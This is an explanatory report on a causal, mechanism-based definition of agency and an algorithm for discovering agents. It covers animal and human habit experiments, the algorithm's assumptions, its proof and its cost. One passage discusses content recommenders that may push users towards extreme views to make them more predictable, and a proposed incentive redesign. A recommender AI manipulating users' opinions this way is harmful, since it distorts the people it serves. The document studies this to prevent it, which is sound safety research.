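An experimenter who sees no adaptation at first may see it after waiting longer. In the first 20 runs after the cheese moves, the mouse that tries each direction ten times finds 10 pieces of cheese on average. The clockwork mouse finds 6, and a mouse that switched at once would find 14. Someone who looked only at the first run would see no adaptation in a mouse that happened to start on the right. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues propose measuring the speed of adaptation by changing mechanisms for different lengths of time, from human timescales to evolutionary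 ones. Their example is that a person who notices the cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations.

Over a long enough time, things that seem entirely mechanical adapt. Kenton and colleagues imagine someone altering a heater so that it cools the room. The existing thermostat would still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat. The thermostat together with the process that created it therefore adapts and counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards, in the same way. Training in a different environment would have produced a different policy, so the training process is an agent. The learned policy is frozen after training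 and in general is not an agent.

| Change | Does not adapt by itself | Adapts, given time and information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The heater cools the room | the thermostat | the thermostat and its designers |
| Actions have different effects | the frozen policy | the training process |
| Humans evolve in a different world | the spinal reflex | evolution |

The last row comes from an exchange between Carey and Everitt in the comments on Kenton and colleagues' post. Carey asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubted that such questions have objectively right answers. Everitt replied that the reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it reflects a decision by evolution, much as a thermostat gets its agency from its designers.

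Testing the right-hand column requires changing the mechanism before the creation process begins, or at least while it is still running. For example, altering a heater today can't show how the people who designed its thermostat ten years ago would have responded to the change. For a trained policy, the experiment requires retraining from scratch in the altered environment, which is feasible for a small program and expensive for a large one. For evolution, it is mostly a thought experiment.

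Leventov complained that most readers think of agents as physical objects, and that a thermostat plus its design history is not an object in the usual sense. This is a fair point about the word "agent". Kenton and colleagues admit that considering the creation process may seem inconvenient, but they think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from it. I would focus less on what counts as an agent.

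A conclusion about whether something adapts is clearer if it includes the system and the time allowed. For example, the thermostat does not adapt within a day, but the thermostat and its designers together might adapt within a year or two.

### Frozen policies that still adapt

A policy with frozen parameters may still change its behaviour. For example, a toy mouse could run a fixed program that tries each direction ten times, then keeps to the one that gave more cheese. It nearly always settles on the right when q = 0.9 and on the left when q = 0.1. If h is the mouse's record of earlier runs and F is the program, then d = F(h). F is the same in every regime, but the mouse's behaviour from run 21 onwards differs because h differs.

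Whether this toy passes the test depends on what counts as one episode. If an episode is a single run, the toy's memory carries over between episodes, D̃ changes with q, and the toy adapts. If an episode is a hundred runs that start with a blank memory, the decision rule is F itself, which never changes. The bandit algorithm that Kenton and colleagues use in their derivation can be a fixed program of this kind, and their method labels its choice as a decision. Their remark about frozen policies therefore holds for policies that respond only to the current situation, but not for policies that carry information about consequences from one run to the next.

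Language models are an important case because their output depends on the text in their context, even when their parameters stay fixed. MacDermott and colleagues observe that people can teach them some things in the prompt. They borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's scale, which distinguishes agents that adapt by evolution, experience, planning and learning from others, and they place language models at the top, with those that learn from others. If they are right, a model with fixed parameters can adapt within a single conversation. But they make the point in passing and report no experiment, so they don't establish how reliably models adapt this way or to which kinds of change.

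The mouse's regimes would make a simple experiment. An experimenter could keep the model's parameters fixed, describe the ice and the cheese in the prompt, vary p and q, and check whether the model picks the better direction each time. A harder version would replace the numbers with a record of past runs. A model that can use a description of the consequences but can't infer them from past runs might pass the first version and fail the second. Changing the story would also be sensible, since the mouse appears in a published paper and a model may have learned the answers in training.

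Even if a model passed both versions, a sceptic could still draw the prompt as an object-level variable with an information edge into D, since it is an input, and describe the model as a fixed process that turns prompts into choices. This redrawing gives no reason to treat the model differently from the real mouse, because one could redraw the mouse in the same way, with its memories as the input and the laws governing its brain as the fixed process.

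In his exchange with Carey, Everitt suggested calling systems "proper agents" if they are agentic in themselves and do not just inherit their agency from evolution, design or training. Humans would qualify, since they can adapt to a new environment without evolving again, but he thought an ant probably would not. A language model that adapts within its context would seem to qualify too, at least for changes it can learn about from text.

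## Experiments on goal-directed action and habit

Psychologists have tested rats in much the same way as the mouse on the ice. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press to get the food, or it may press out of habit, because after many rewarded presses the sight of the lever is enough to set off the movement. In both cases it presses briskly and eats the food, so its behaviour in training does not show why it presses.

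A goal-directed rat has to know that pressing a lever produces food and judge whether it wants the food now, as de Wit, Kindt and colleagues explain in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018). Experimenters can therefore change how much the rat values the food, or whether getting the food depends on pressing, and see whether the pressing changes. Both changes are mechanism interventions.

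### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one type of food and gave them a second type regardless of what they did. They then devalued one food for each group, teaching an experimental group to dislike the food it had pressed for and a control group to dislike the free food. Researchers usually create such an aversion by letting the rat eat the food away from the lever and then making it nauseous with lithium chloride, so that it cannot learn that illness follows pressing.

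When the rats could press the lever again but got no food, those averse to the earned food pressed less than those averse to the free food. Both groups had eaten both foods and learned to dislike one, so a general effect of illness cannot explain the difference. A later test, in which the rats could earn food again, confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same whether the rats had received the two foods on separate days or alternately within each session. If food merely strengthened a tendency to press, without the rats learning which food pressing produced, it should not have mattered which food they disliked.

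The absence of food in the test is essential. Suppose a rat has no idea what pressing leads to. It just has a habit strength V, which after each press moves a tenth of the way towards the value r of whatever followed:

V ← V + 0.1(r − V)

Suppose V starts at 1, and a pellet is worth 1 to a rat that likes pellets and −1 to a rat that has learned to dislike them. If presses bring pellets, then after ten presses V is still 1 for the rat that likes them but about −0.3 for the rat that dislikes them. The second rat would stop pressing, even though it never expected anything from the lever. If presses bring nothing, r is 0 and V falls to about 0.35 for both rats. So if the rats press differently when no food comes, the difference must come from their having learned earlier that pressing brings these pellets and, separately, that these pellets are bad.

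Some real rats behave like this simple habit learner. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed as much as rats without one while presses earned no food. When presses earned pellets again, the averse rats pressed less.

A habit therefore differs somewhat from a fixed process. These rats adapted when pressing produced pellets, although they behaved like the clockwork mouse when it didn't. Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the rats' pressing would count as a decision if the test gave them time to learn from the pellets. The devaluation test is stricter because the rat must adapt before experiencing the new consequence of pressing.

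A rat that meets this standard was pressing for something that the aversion took away. That could be the pellets' taste or their nourishment, since a rat that refuses to eat them gets neither.

### Overtraining

Adams reported in 1982 that extensively trained rats keep pressing a lever for food they have learned to dislike, while moderately trained rats press less. The usual explanation is that two systems control behaviour: a planning system, which selects actions using knowledge of their outcomes, and a habit system, which strengthens the link between a cue and a movement each time a reward follows. Repetition gradually shifts control from the planning system to the habit system.

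Rescorla and Colwill (1985) reported the opposite result in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*. Differences in training may explain the conflicting results. De Wit and colleagues note that rats that can choose between responses during training stay goal-directed even after extensive training, and that interval schedules make rats less sensitive to devaluation than ratio schedules do.

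On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so pressing twice as fast earns twice as much. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. If that time averages 10 seconds, a rat that presses at random moments, once a second on average, gets food about every 11 seconds. Pressing twice as fast only shortens this to 10.5 seconds. According to one theory, habits form when an animal no longer experiences much connection between how fast it presses and how much food it gets. Well-practised rats press at a nearly constant rate, so they would experience little of this connection on either schedule.

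### Contingency degradation

Experimenters can also leave the food as attractive as ever and remove its dependence on pressing. A simple measure of this dependence is

ΔP = Pr(food | press) − Pr(food | no press)

Suppose food arrives in 10% of the seconds in which the rat presses and never otherwise, so ΔP = 0.1. The experimenter then starts delivering food in 10% of the seconds without a press too. Now ΔP = 0, and the rat gains nothing by pressing. This change is called contingency degradation, and a goal-directed rat should press less once it notices.

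Free food could also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it busy at the food tray. To control for this, an experimenter can train the rat on two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar water, and then give free pellets only. A full or busy rat would neglect both levers, but a goal-directed rat would mainly neglect the pellet lever. Free pellets may also put the rat off pellets for a while, so it is best to test the rat later, when it is hungry again, with neither lever giving food.

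Contingency degradation does not show that the rat plans, because the rat needs experience with the new arrangement before it can respond to it. A habit learner that compares the rewards from pressing and not pressing would also come to press less. Devaluation followed by a test without food rules out this kind of relearning.

Devaluation has a weakness of its own, which degradation can help with, because a response may depend on how attractive the food is without depending on whether the response produces it. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1*, one group of rats given amphetamine kept pressing for food they had learned to dislike. In the same test, rats with the aversion visited the food tray at 39% of their earlier rate, whether or not they had received the drug, compared with 109% for rats without the aversion. Expecting something nasty might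 be enough to keep a rat away from the tray, even if it has never learned what its visits achieve. Testing this would require changing what the visits achieve. The contrast between pressing and visiting the tray also shows that a single rat can be sensitive to an outcome's value in one behaviour but not in another, so labels such as "decision" apply to particular behaviours, not whole animals.

### Habits in people

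People pass the devaluation test after moderate training. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes an experiment in which Valentin and colleagues taught people two actions that led to two different foods, then let them eat one of the foods until they wanted no more. When tested with neither action producing food, the participants took the action that had led to that food less often.

In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that longer training makes people less sensitive to a drop in a reward's value, as Adams had found in rats. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks while lying in a brain scanner. The 16 people who trained for one day pressed less for a snack after eating their fill of it, but the 15 who trained for three days kept pressing.

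De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce such an effect and failed each time. In their first experiment, participants pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to the left or right wrist. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told participants that it would receive no more shocks. Participants' avoidance of shocks to that wrist fell by 74%, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and longer training made no significant difference. The table lists all five experiments. The Bayes factor is the probability of the data if training does not affect sensitivity to devaluation, divided by their probability if it does, so values above 1 favour no effect.

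| What lost its value | People | Shorter training | Longer training | Bayes factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shock to one wrist | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue | 1.77 |
| Unpleasant noise in one ear | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue | 0.71 |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue | 4.04 |
| Snacks, in New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses | 3.96 |
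| Snacks, in Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses | 3.71 |

The shock and noise experiments provide little evidence either way. The noise result slightly favours an effect, but people given 96 trials were, if anything, more sensitive than people given 48, the opposite of what habit formation predicts. The other three experiments provide moderate evidence against an effect. The snack experiments are the most informative because they closely followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure.

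In their replication, De Wit and colleagues reminded participants every day that they could stop pressing if they wanted no more snacks, whereas Tricomi and colleagues gave this instruction only on the first day. The one-day group in 2009 had therefore heard it shortly before the test, while the three-day group had heard it two days earlier and may have forgotten it. De Wit and colleagues suspect that this difference in procedure is minor. They also suggest that the noise and stress of the scanner may have helped habits to form.

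Later work counts against the scanner explanation. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes two repetitions of the experiment that found no effect of training, one by Gera and colleagues in a scanner and one by Pool and colleagues at several sites. Most participants in both studies barely changed their pressing after eating their fill, even after a single day's training. Pool, Gera and their colleagues concluded that the task creates habits so quickly that further training has no additional effect.

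Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspected that these participants still wanted the snacks, since someone who is full can earn crisps to eat later. To test this, they replaced the snacks with diamonds and gold bars worth money, and after training announced that gold would now cost money. Among their 107 students, longer training again had no significant effect on sensitivity to devaluation. A statistical method sorted participants by how much their pressing had changed, placing 71 in a sensitive group and 36 in a less sensitive one. The sensitive group contained 31 of the 55 people with short training (56%) and 40 of the 52 with long training (77%), so extra training did not make people more habitual here.

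People who rated the devalued outcome as less unpleasant also tended to change their pressing less. The rank correlation was 0.32 in the money experiment, and 0.20 and 0.28 when Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the data of Pool and Gera. These correlations are modest, so incomplete devaluation may not explain all of the persistence. But they are a good reason to check whether each participant has stopped wanting the outcome before calling their behaviour a habit. The sorting method also wrongly put some people who never pressed for gold in the test into the less sensitive group, because they had hardly pressed for anything in training.

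### Strong habits or weak planning

Someone who keeps responding for an outcome they no longer want may have a strong habit, or may be bad at overriding an ordinary one. De Wit and colleagues stress that the devaluation test cannot distinguish these two possibilities. For example, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do worse on such tests. In one study, their performance was related to how well they knew which responses led to which outcomes, not to how well they knew which cue called for which response. This suggests that their difficulty lies in goal-directed control.

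If healthy people can override their habits, those habits should appear when people have no time to override them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which key to press for each of four cues, in one session or over four days. The experimenters then changed the correct key for two of the cues. People with four days' practice pressed the old key more often than people with one session, but only when they had very little time to prepare.

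This is better evidence that practice builds habits in people, though the experimenters changed the correct response rather than the value of an outcome. Time pressure alone may not be enough to reveal habits. In Amsterdam, de Wit and colleagues added a fast test in which each cue stayed on the screen for only 0.8 seconds and participants had to respond only for the snack they preferred. Out of 27 chances for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the one they wanted and fewer than 3 times for the other, again with no significant effect of training. This may be because holding back a habitual movement is easier than replacing it with a different one.

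Laboratory training may also be too short. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which new habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range of 18 to 254. They also mention a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate more stale popcorn than others did in a cinema, but not in a meeting room. A test in an unfamiliar laboratory could miss such habits.

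### The two-step task

An outcome can be devalued only once or twice in an experiment, so devaluation yields few measurements per person. The two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, uses a long series of choices to test for planning. In each trial, a person chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to a different one of two places, but sometimes leads to the other. The person may receive a reward there, and the chances of reward change over time.

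A simplified version has options A and B and rooms X and Y. A leads to X 70% of the time and to Y otherwise, and B does the reverse. One room pays out on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the two rates occasionally swap. Suppose someone chooses B, ends up in X, and gets paid. A person using a model-free strategy, which repeats rewarded choices, will choose B again. A person using a model-based strategy will reason that X seems to be the better room and switch to A, which is more likely to lead there.

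Akam, Costa and Dayan showed in 2015 that strategies that involve no planning can produce choices that look like planning in this task. In the simplified version, it is enough to choose A after a reward in X or no reward in Y, and B otherwise. The table compares this rule with a repeater, who switches after every unrewarded trial, and with a planner who remembers only the last trial.

| Last trial | Repeater's next choice | Planner's next choice | Rule's next choice |
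| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A led to X, paid | A | A | A |
| B led to X, paid | B | A | A |
| A led to X, unpaid | B | B | B |
| B led to X, unpaid | A | B | B |

The reverse holds for trials that end in Y. The rule always gives the same choice as the planner, but it contains no information about where A and B lead. A person could learn it as a habit, because choosing A after a payment in X has usually worked well.

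Experimenters can distinguish a planner from a rule-follower by also changing the routes, so that A now leads to Y 70% of the time and B leads to X 70% of the time. A planner who knows this will choose B to get to X, while a rule-follower will still choose A.

| | Paid trials, old routes | Paid trials, new routes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeater | 53% | 53% |
| Planner | 57% | 57% |
| Rule | 57% | 43% |

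The repeater does equally well on both sets of routes, because it learns only from which option paid. A steady success rate is therefore not enough to identify a planner, and the experimenter also has to look at individual choices. She should tell participants about the new routes, or show them the routes without payments, and then look at their first few choices, because someone who follows the rule could learn a new one given enough paid trials. Rats with a habit likewise stop pressing once the disliked pellets return.

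Another check is to give the same people a devaluation test, as Gillan, Otto and colleagues did in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (2015). According to de Wit and colleagues, people whose two-step choices looked more like planning adjusted more when an outcome lost its value. A rule about rooms X and Y would not help anyone adjust in this way, so the two-step scores probably reflect some real planning, although people who pay more attention might do better on both tests. The model-free scores did not predict how people did on the devaluation test, which casts doubt on using them as a measure of habit.

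Changing the routes is the more direct test for an individual, but it works best with routes that are new to them, because someone who has practised with both sets of routes could have learned a separate rule for each.

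## An algorithm that labels decisions and utilities

The rat experiments change either how much the rat wants an outcome or whether its behaviour produces that outcome. Kenton and colleagues combine similar changes in an algorithm. It takes a set of unlabelled variables and the results of experiments on them, and returns an influence diagram with the arrows drawn in and each decision and utility labelled and assigned to an agent.

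The 2022 paper proves that the output is correct under five assumptions. Its abstract describes an algorithm for "discovering agents from empirical data". The abstract of the 2023 journal version, reprinted in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), narrows this to discovering "the presence of agents" "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions". The new wording describes the 2022 algorithm more accurately, because that algorithm already needed both the variables and the assumptions.

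### Finding the arrows

The algorithm begins by testing every ordered pair of variables. To find out whether W directly affects V, the experimenter sets all the other variables to fixed values, sets W to one value and then to another, and compares the two distributions of V. If they differ, she draws an arrow from W to V. If not, she repeats the comparison with the other variables at different values, and leaves the arrow out only if changing W never changes the distribution of V. Kenton and colleagues call this leave-one-out causal discovery, because each experiment sets every variable except one.

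Holding the other variables fixed separates direct effects from indirect ones. The mouse's direction D affects whether it finds cheese, U, only through its position X. If the experimenter puts the mouse on the right square, its chance of cheese is the same whichever way it had meant to go, so there is no arrow from D to U. She has to try several settings because an effect can be absent in some of them. For example, X does not depend on D when the mouse slips exactly half the time, but it does when the mouse slips a quarter of the time.

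She then does the same with the mechanism variables. The mouse's model has six variables (D, X, U and their mechanisms) and therefore 30 ordered pairs. Seven are arrows. Two are D → X and X → U, and another three connect each mechanism to its own variable. The last two are X̃ → D̃ and Ũ → D̃, because the mouse's rule depends on the ice and on the location of the cheese.

Before going further, the algorithm checks that each ordinary variable has exactly one mechanism pointing to it and that no ordinary variable points to a mechanism. If either check fails, it stops with an error. A mouse that noticed the floor tilting before a single run and immediately changed its rule would cause this error, because its rule would be responding to an object-level intervention.

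### Two cutting tests

An arrow into D̃ shows that the mouse's rule responds to something, but not why. The mouse responds to the ice even though it only wants cheese. The scent follower, which heads for whichever side the cheese has usually been on, responds to the cheese regardless of where its own movements lead. The algorithm therefore applies two tests to each arrow W̃ → Ṽ between mechanisms. The paper doesn't name them, so this report calls them the "goal test" and the "effect test".

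- **Goal test:** Cut W off from its children (the variables it points to), so that W no longer affects anything else in the model. Ṽ must still respond to W̃ in at least one such setting. If it does, W matters for its own sake and not just for its further effects.
- **Effect test:** Cut V off from its children, so that V no longer affects anything. Ṽ must now stop responding to W̃ in every such setting. If it does, Ṽ was responding because of what V brings about.

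An arrow that passes both tests is a terminal edge. To make a cut, the experimenter replaces the child's mechanism with one that ignores all of the child's parents. She must do this before the agents settle on their rules, because both tests depend on how agents behave when they know the link is gone.

The table below shows how this works for the mouse, using only mechanisms without randomness. The ice can always send the mouse left, always send it right, send it where it meant to go, or send it to the opposite side. There can be cheese on both sides, on neither, or on one. Each cell gives the mouse's best direction. Brackets mark ties, which this mouse breaks by going right.

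| Where the mouse ends up | Cheese on both sides | No cheese | Cheese on the right | Cheese on the left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always on the left | (right) | (right) | (right) | (right) |
| Always on the right | (right) | (right) | (right) | (right) |
| Where it meant to go | (right) | (right) | right | left |
| On the opposite side | (right) | (right) | left | right |

We test Ũ → D̃ first. When the mouse ends up where it meant to go, moving the cheese from right to left changes the mouse's rule. U has no children, so the goal test cuts nothing and the arrow passes. The effect test cuts X off from D, which leaves only the top two rows. The mouse goes right throughout these rows, wherever the cheese is, so the arrow passes this test too and is terminal.

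The edge X̃ → D̃ fails the goal test. Cutting U off from X leaves only the first two columns, where the mouse's position doesn't affect its chance of cheese. The mouse's rule doesn't change from row to row in either column, so it no longer responds to the ice. This shows that the mouse cares about its position only as a means to cheese.

Suppose instead that the right square is sunny and the mouse likes sitting there, even without cheese. In the "no cheese" column, the mouse would go right when the ice takes it where it meant to go, and left when the ice takes it to the opposite side. X̃ → D̃ would pass both tests, and both X and U would count as utilities.

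The scent follower fails the effect test. Even if the experimenter always puts it on the left square, it still turns towards the cheese, so its response cannot depend on what turning achieves. The test is essentially contingency degradation, the experiment in which free food makes pressing a lever pointless.

### From edges to labels

If a terminal edge runs from W̃ to Ṽ, then V is a decision and W is a utility. All other variables are chance variables. In the mouse example, the only terminal edge runs from Ũ to D̃, so D is a decision, U is a utility and X is a chance variable.

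The algorithm also uses terminal edges to determine which decisions and utilities belong to the same agent. It ignores the direction of these edges and puts everything they connect into one group. For example, Kenton and colleagues consider a system that makes two decisions in a row, either of which a human may override. Terminal edges run from the mechanism of a single utility to both decision rules, so both decisions belong to one agent. Other edges run from the mechanisms for overriding to the decision rules, since knowing how the human will step in is usually useful. These edges are not terminal, because being overridden matters to the system only through its effect on utility.

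When there are no agents, the algorithm returns an ordinary causal graph. In the paper's example, X causes Y and Y causes Z. X might be rainfall, Y the level of a river and Z the speed of a waterwheel. Widening the river changes how its level depends on rainfall, but not how the wheel's speed depends on the level. No arrows run between the mechanisms, so the algorithm finds no terminal edges and labels no decisions. The clockwork mouse gives the same result because its rule never changes.

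### An actor and a critic

The paper's main two-agent example is a common design in reinforcement learning called actor-critic. The critic produces a score for each available action, and these scores together form the variable Q. The actor sees the scores and picks an action A. The action leads to a state S, which determines a reward R. The actor wants to pick the action with the highest score, so its utility is the score of the chosen action, Y = Q(A). The critic wants this score to match the reward, so its utility is

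W = −(R − Y)²

Suppose that going left brings a reward of 2 and going right brings 5. An accurate critic scores them 2 and 5, the actor goes right, and W is 0. The experimenter then changes how states follow from actions, so that going right brings only 1. If the critic kept its old scores, the actor would still go right and W would be −(1 − 5)² = −16. If the critic changes its scores to 2 and 1, the actor goes left and W is 0.

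The actor's action has changed, but it still follows the same rule of picking whichever action has the highest score. If the experimenter had held the critic's scores at 2 and 5, the actor would have kept going right. Leave-one-out discovery therefore finds an arrow from S̃ to Q̃, but none from S̃ to Ã.

If the experimenter holds the other agents' rules fixed, she also doesn't have to work out which equilibrium the agents will reach, because she sees one agent's best response to rules she chose. Fixing the rules is easy when the other agents are programs, but much harder when they are firms.

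The edge from S̃ to Q̃ is not terminal, because the critic would have no reason to respond to how states come about if the reward no longer depended on the state. The terminal edges run from Ỹ to Ã and from W̃ to Q̃. These two edges are not connected, so the algorithm finds two agents, the actor with utility Y and the critic with utility W.

Kenton and colleagues use this example to answer a doubt that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raised about analysing incentives with influence diagrams. If the actor is drawn as an ordinary mechanism and the critic as the only agent, which seems reasonable, neither the state nor the reward lies on a path from the critic's scores to its utility. The standard single-agent analysis then implies that the system is not trying to influence either of them, although in any practical sense it is. The algorithm avoids this mistake by labelling the actor's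 choice as a decision, but it does not supply a correct analysis. Kenton and colleagues say that this would require a concept of incentives that covers what the actor and critic do jointly. They also give a diagram of the same system with fewer variables and one agent, in which the standard analysis correctly finds an incentive to influence both the state and the reward.

### The five assumptions

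The proof that the algorithm gives the right diagram relies on five assumptions.

1. Every agent has at least one decision and one utility. Its decisions affect its utilities in a way that links them all into a single group, and no link joins the groups of two different agents. This guarantees that each decision has some effect for the tests to detect, and that the groups match the agents.
2. Whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms, the agents know about it and choose rules that maximise their expected utility in every situation. This ensures that an agent changes its rule when the old one stops being optimal.
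3. An agent ranks equally good rules in a fixed order and picks the first. Without this, an agent might switch rules for no reason during the effect test, and a genuine decision would fail.
4. Only decisions have terminal edges running into their mechanisms. This prevents a chance variable from passing both tests.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents, or take any constant value if it has none. This lets her create a situation in which the agent has a reason to change its rule.

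Finding the decisions requires less than this if some false positives are acceptable. According to Kenton and colleagues, the model has to include either the utility or a variable between the decision and the utility, and the agent has to care about it enough to adapt. The experimenter also has to be able to make changes that alter the agent's best policy, and the agent has to be able to respond to them.

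### Why the labels are correct

Suppose D is a decision and U is one of the utilities it affects. The experimenter picks a path from D to U and makes each variable on it copy the one before, so that U = D. She also makes sure that no variable off the path depends on D. The agent chooses D = 1. She then inverts the last step, so that U = 1 − D, and the agent switches to D = 0. In the mouse example, she moves the cheese from right to left, with the ice set so that the mouse always ends up on the side it chose.

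The agent switches even when U is cut off from its children, so Ũ → D̃ passes the goal test. If the experimenter cuts D off from its children, D no longer affects the agent's utility, so all rules are equally good and the agent keeps the first one in its order. The arrow therefore also passes the effect test, and the algorithm correctly labels D as a decision and U as a utility.

The proof also has to show that no other variable gets these labels. Suppose W is not a utility. In the goal test, the experimenter cuts W off from its children and fixes every mechanism except W̃ and the agent's decision rule. Changing W̃ can then affect only W, which the agent does not value. Every rule has the same expected utility as before, so the agent has no reason to switch, and no terminal edge runs from W̃ to a decision rule.

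The algorithm might also mistake chance variables for decisions. The proof rules this out using the fourth assumption, that only decisions have incoming terminal edges, which means that a fixed process never passes both tests. Kenton and colleagues present this as a weak form of the principle that mechanisms are independent of one another, and it is plausible for ice and rivers. But it means that half of the result about decisions is an assumption about the world, which the theorem does not prove.

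The rest of the proof concerns the arrows and the grouping of nodes by agent. The arrows are correct because leave-one-out discovery follows the definition of a direct effect, and for information edges the experimenter can impose a decision rule that uses everything the agent observes. The groups are correct because each terminal edge links a decision to a utility of the same agent, and the first assumption ensures that these links connect all of that agent's decisions and utilities and no other agent's.

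### Converting a diagram back

Kenton and colleagues also give an algorithm for the opposite conversion. It starts from a labelled diagram, adds a mechanism for each variable and works out which arrows should run between the mechanisms. A modeller could use it to see which experiments should change which decision rules if an assumed diagram is right.

The conversion uses s-reachability, a criterion Koller and Milch introduced to find which decision rules matter when choosing another. Kenton and colleagues apply it to variables of every type. To check whether V's mechanism matters for a decision D, the algorithm gives V an imaginary parent V̂, which represents the different ways V might work. V is s-reachable from D if V̂ can provide information about the agent's utilities downstream of D to someone who already knows D and everything the agent observes when choosing it. If so, the algorithm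 draws an arrow from Ṽ to D̃.

For the mouse, both X and U are s-reachable from D. Someone who knows that the mouse has chosen to go right can still learn more about its chance of getting the cheese by finding out how slippery the ice is or where the cheese usually is.

The job market example shows how observation can remove an arrow. Suppose a fraction h of workers are hard-working and the firm knows nothing about individual applicants. Hiring an applicant is worth 3h − 2(1 − h) = 5h − 2 to the firm, and rejecting one is worth −h. The firm should hire if h is above one third, so its rule depends on the mechanism for temperament. If the firm could see each worker's temperament, it would hire the hard workers and reject the lazy ones whatever h was. Temperament would then no longer be s-reachable from the hiring decision, so the arrow would disappear.

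The algorithm marks an arrow from Ũ to D̃ as terminal if U is one of the agent's utilities and some path from D to U passes through no other utility of that agent. Under the five assumptions, converting a labelled diagram into a mechanised graph and back returns the original diagram.

The round trip can lose information when it starts from a mechanised graph. It is guaranteed to return the original graph only if that graph comes from a game that satisfies the five assumptions and every mechanism that responds to another mechanism has an incoming terminal edge. The scent follower breaks the second condition. The algorithm labels its direction "chance", and the labelled diagram cannot show that the location of the cheese still affects its rule.

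This matters for a 2021 proposal by Everitt and colleagues. Content recommenders may push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict, so they suggested rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their diagram, the user's later opinions do not affect the recommender's utility, so it has no incentive to change them.

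Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on where the predictions come from. If they come from past data on users' clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the predictions, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then adapt to how it influences people, which is what the proposal was meant to prevent. When this happens, the labelled diagram looks the same, but the mechanised graph has an extra arrow from the mechanism for the user's later opinions to the mechanism for predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the standard analysis of incentives only when no arrows run into the mechanisms of chance and utility variables.

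### Counting the experiments

In the discussion of Kenton and colleagues' work, a reader asked how much computation the method would need. Kenton had not considered this in detail, but thought the running time would grow with the square of the number of variables, as the number of pairs does. However, for each pair, the algorithm as written goes through the possible settings of all the other variables, and the number of settings grows much faster.

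The mouse's system is about as small as such systems get. D, X and U each have two possible values. With only deterministic mechanisms, D̃ has two values (always left and always right), while X̃ and Ũ have four each. An experiment that leaves out D sets the other five variables, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 128 such experiments. Leaving out X, U or D̃ also gives 128 experiments each, and leaving out X̃ or Ũ gives 64 each, for a total of 640.

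Most of these are unnecessary if the experimenter already knows something about the system. If she knows the arrows between D, X and U, knows that neither the ice nor the cheese responds to the mouse, and makes her object-level interventions too late to affect the mouse's rule, she needs only the 16 regimes in the mouse's table, which include both cutting tests. She should not pick just a couple of them, because the mouse goes right in 14 of the 16, so two chosen at random have a 77% chance of showing no difference.

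Larger systems quickly become impractical to analyze. A binary variable with one binary parent has four possible deterministic mechanisms. With two parents it has 16, with three 256, and with four 65,536. Kenton and colleagues note that there may be more efficient procedures than leave-one-out discovery, but that faster ones usually need stronger assumptions. Kenton also suggested merging variables. He expected this to preserve whether the system contains any agents, but not how many there are or which variables count as decisions. He had no results to support this.

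Each regime can also require substantial resources, because the agent has to adapt to it. A policy that stays frozen after training must be retrained for each regime, so 16 regimes require 16 training runs.

Random variation is another problem, since the proof assumes that the experimenter knows every distribution exactly. The 16 regimes include 48 pairs that differ only in the ice or only in the cheese. If she tested each pair at the usual 5% significance level, an animal that chose at random and never adapted would produce 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false alarms on average. One false alarm is enough to create an arrow that should not be there or, in the effect test, to reject a genuine terminal edge. Anyone applying the algorithm to real data would therefore need a stricter threshold and many more runs in each regime.

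### From proof to practice

In each of their examples, Kenton and colleagues specify the system themselves and reason out what the experiments would show. They do not report running the algorithm on data. Reasoning through hypothetical experiments is a legitimate use of the method, and they recommend it for resolving confusion about which diagram is correct, but the result can only be as reliable as the modeller's beliefs about how the system would respond. They also hope the algorithm can be applied automatically where experiments are easy to run, such as in software simulations.

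MacDermott and Everitt, who co-wrote the original paper, later worked on *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which calls the algorithm "theoretical rather than something that can be applied in practice". Its experiments, on simulated agents in a small grid world, instead measure how well one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it is pursuing some goal.

In the discussion of the 2022 paper, Everitt had already called the existence of practical algorithms "almost irrelevant" and said he saw the paper's main value as clarifying concepts. Carey agreed that it clarified some concepts, but thought it did more to show how hard it is to identify agents than how to do it.

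The mouse would still make a good first trial because the correct labels are known in advance. Someone could train a small learning program in each of the 16 regimes and check that the algorithm labels D, X and U correctly, then repeat the trial with the scent follower, whose direction should be labelled a chance variable. Any wrong label would point to a problem with the training, the statistics or the assumptions.

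## When the algorithm's labels are wrong or depend on the model

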